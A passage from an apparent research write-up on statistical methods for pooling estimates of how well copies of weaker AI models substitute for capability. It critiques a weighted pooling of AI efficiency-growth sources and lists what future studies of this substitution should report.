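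Some results don't fit the formula. For example, the Pythia models' failure on programming problems gave no finite exchange rate. Leaving out such cases because they have no exponent makes copies look like a better substitute for capability than they are.

### Studies that share models or benchmarks

The weights above assume that the studies make independent errors. But faulty questions in a benchmark affect every study that uses it, and a model's unusual strengths or weaknesses affect every study that tests it. Ten studies whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are about as informative as 1.8 independent studies, although the standard formula treats all ten as independent.

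The random-effects calculation can't detect an error that all the studies share, because it estimates τ from the disagreement between them. Suppose several studies measure capability on the ECI, and we convert all their exponents to effective training compute by assuming that a tenfold increase adds 15 points. If the true figure is lower, every converted exponent is too high by the same proportion. The exponents may still agree closely, in which case the pooled interval will be narrow but centered too high.

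Several estimates of γ overlap more directly. Greenblatt's overlaps with Davidson's, and Cunningham and colleagues' range draws on work by Villalobos and Atkinson. We could treat overlapping estimates as one study, or account for the correlation between their errors when combining them. The second option keeps more information but requires results for each model and task, which studies often don't report.

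### A real case: growth in AI efficiency

Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency growth shows how much depends on the choices behind a pooled figure. It combines growth rates of efficiency and contains no estimate of γ, but a pooled estimate of γ would raise the same problems. Tadepalli uses four sources, with growth rates in natural logarithms:

| What the source measures | Period | Growth per year | Weight |
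|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the price of a fixed score on difficult science questions, apart from cheaper hardware | April 2024 to November 2025 | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Fall in the training compute that language models need for fixed performance | 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| The part of the gain in training efficiency that does not depend on scale | 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 1/6 |
| Fall in the compute needed for a fixed score in image classification | About a decade from 2012 | 0.92 | 1/6 |

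The weighted average is 0.92. The first source gets half the weight because it is the only one about inference, which determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run. Tadepalli doesn't rely on it alone because it covers a small set of open models over a short period, and its compute figures are inferred from prices. The second source, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, finds that the compute needed for a given performance has halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval from 5 to 14 months.

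The weights are a matter of judgement, and they affect the conclusion. The weighted average for efficiency returns is 1.07. Using only the first source would give 1.36, while a simple average of all four sources would give 0.92, which is below the threshold of 1.

The sources also measure different things. The third comes from researchers who retrained older kinds of models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency, of which a factor of 2,700 depended on scale, and Tadepalli uses only the remaining factor of about 2.6. Leaving out gains that depend on scale makes some sense if hardware is going to stop growing. But the second source includes such gains, so the pooled rate combines one estimate of the total gain with another that covers only part of it. If we replaced the third source's growth rate of 0.09 with the rate for its full gain, about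 0.80, the pooled rate would rise to 1.04 and efficiency returns to 1.21.

#### The spread around the pooled rate

Tadepalli calculates the uncertainty by averaging each source's own uncertainty, which leaves out the disagreement between sources. His 95% range for efficiency growth is 0.42 to 2.02, but one of his four sources, at 0.09, is far below it. That source came without an interval, so he gives it the same proportional uncertainty as the second source.

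If we instead choose one source at random for each simulated draw, with probability proportional to its weight, and then draw a value from that source's own range, the standard deviation of the logarithm of efficiency growth rises from 0.40 to about 1.0. By a rough calculation, the share of draws with efficiency returns above 1 barely changes, from 56% to 57%, because draws from the third source now almost never exceed 1 but draws from the first do so more often. Tadepalli's result for the threshold therefore depends fairly little on this choice, although his range for efficiency growth is too narrow.

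The time periods don't match either. Three of the sources begin in 2012, but Tadepalli divides the pooled rate by growth in laboratory staff since late 2022, when laboratories were hiring unusually fast. For the second source, this gives returns of 0.99/0.86 = 1.15. If research labour had grown by only 0.5 a year (an invented figure) over the period that source covers, the returns would be 1.98. Anyone pooling such sources should divide each growth rate by the growth in research labour over the same years before combining the results.

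#### What better data would resolve

Tadepalli also calculates how much each input contributes to the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. He measures this by how much the variance of the simulated outcome (explosion or no explosion) would fall, on average, if we knew that input exactly. Knowing efficiency growth would remove 45% of the variance. Knowing all five other inputs together would remove only 24%, and the rest depends on combinations of efficiency growth with the other inputs. None of the simulation draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth leads to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

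The 45% depends on the range that Tadepalli gives each input, and the wider spread we calculated would probably raise it. His model doesn't include γ, so we can't conclude from this result that measuring efficiency growth is more important than measuring γ. If the model included γ with a range from 0.5 to 2, γ might also account for much of the uncertainty.

### What a study should report

Most of these problems are easier to prevent than to correct later. A study of γ should start with an exchange rate between two named models, because later readers can convert it to any capability scale. It should also report:

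| Information | Why it matters for pooling |
|---|---|
| The standard error of the exchange rate | It determines the weight of the study |
| The tasks, how long they take people, and how the researchers check answers | γ may differ between easily checked and open-ended work |
| The number of copies, tokens and dollars used by each model, and the spending limit | These distinguish gross from net exponents and show whether the exchange rate changes with the budget |
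| The tools available to each model | A model with better tools can look more capable than it is |
| Each model's training compute, release date and training recipe | These help to separate gains from compute and gains from algorithms |
| Results for every task, including those the weaker model never solved | They show where copies cannot replace capability, and how far results from different studies overlap |

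A study that compares one older model with one newer model can't separate the effects of compute and algorithms. Researchers could instead use a small and a large model from each of two generations, as in our four-model example, to measure the slope within each generation and see whether it has changed. They would need to give all four models the same tasks, tools and budgets, and vary the number of copies of each.
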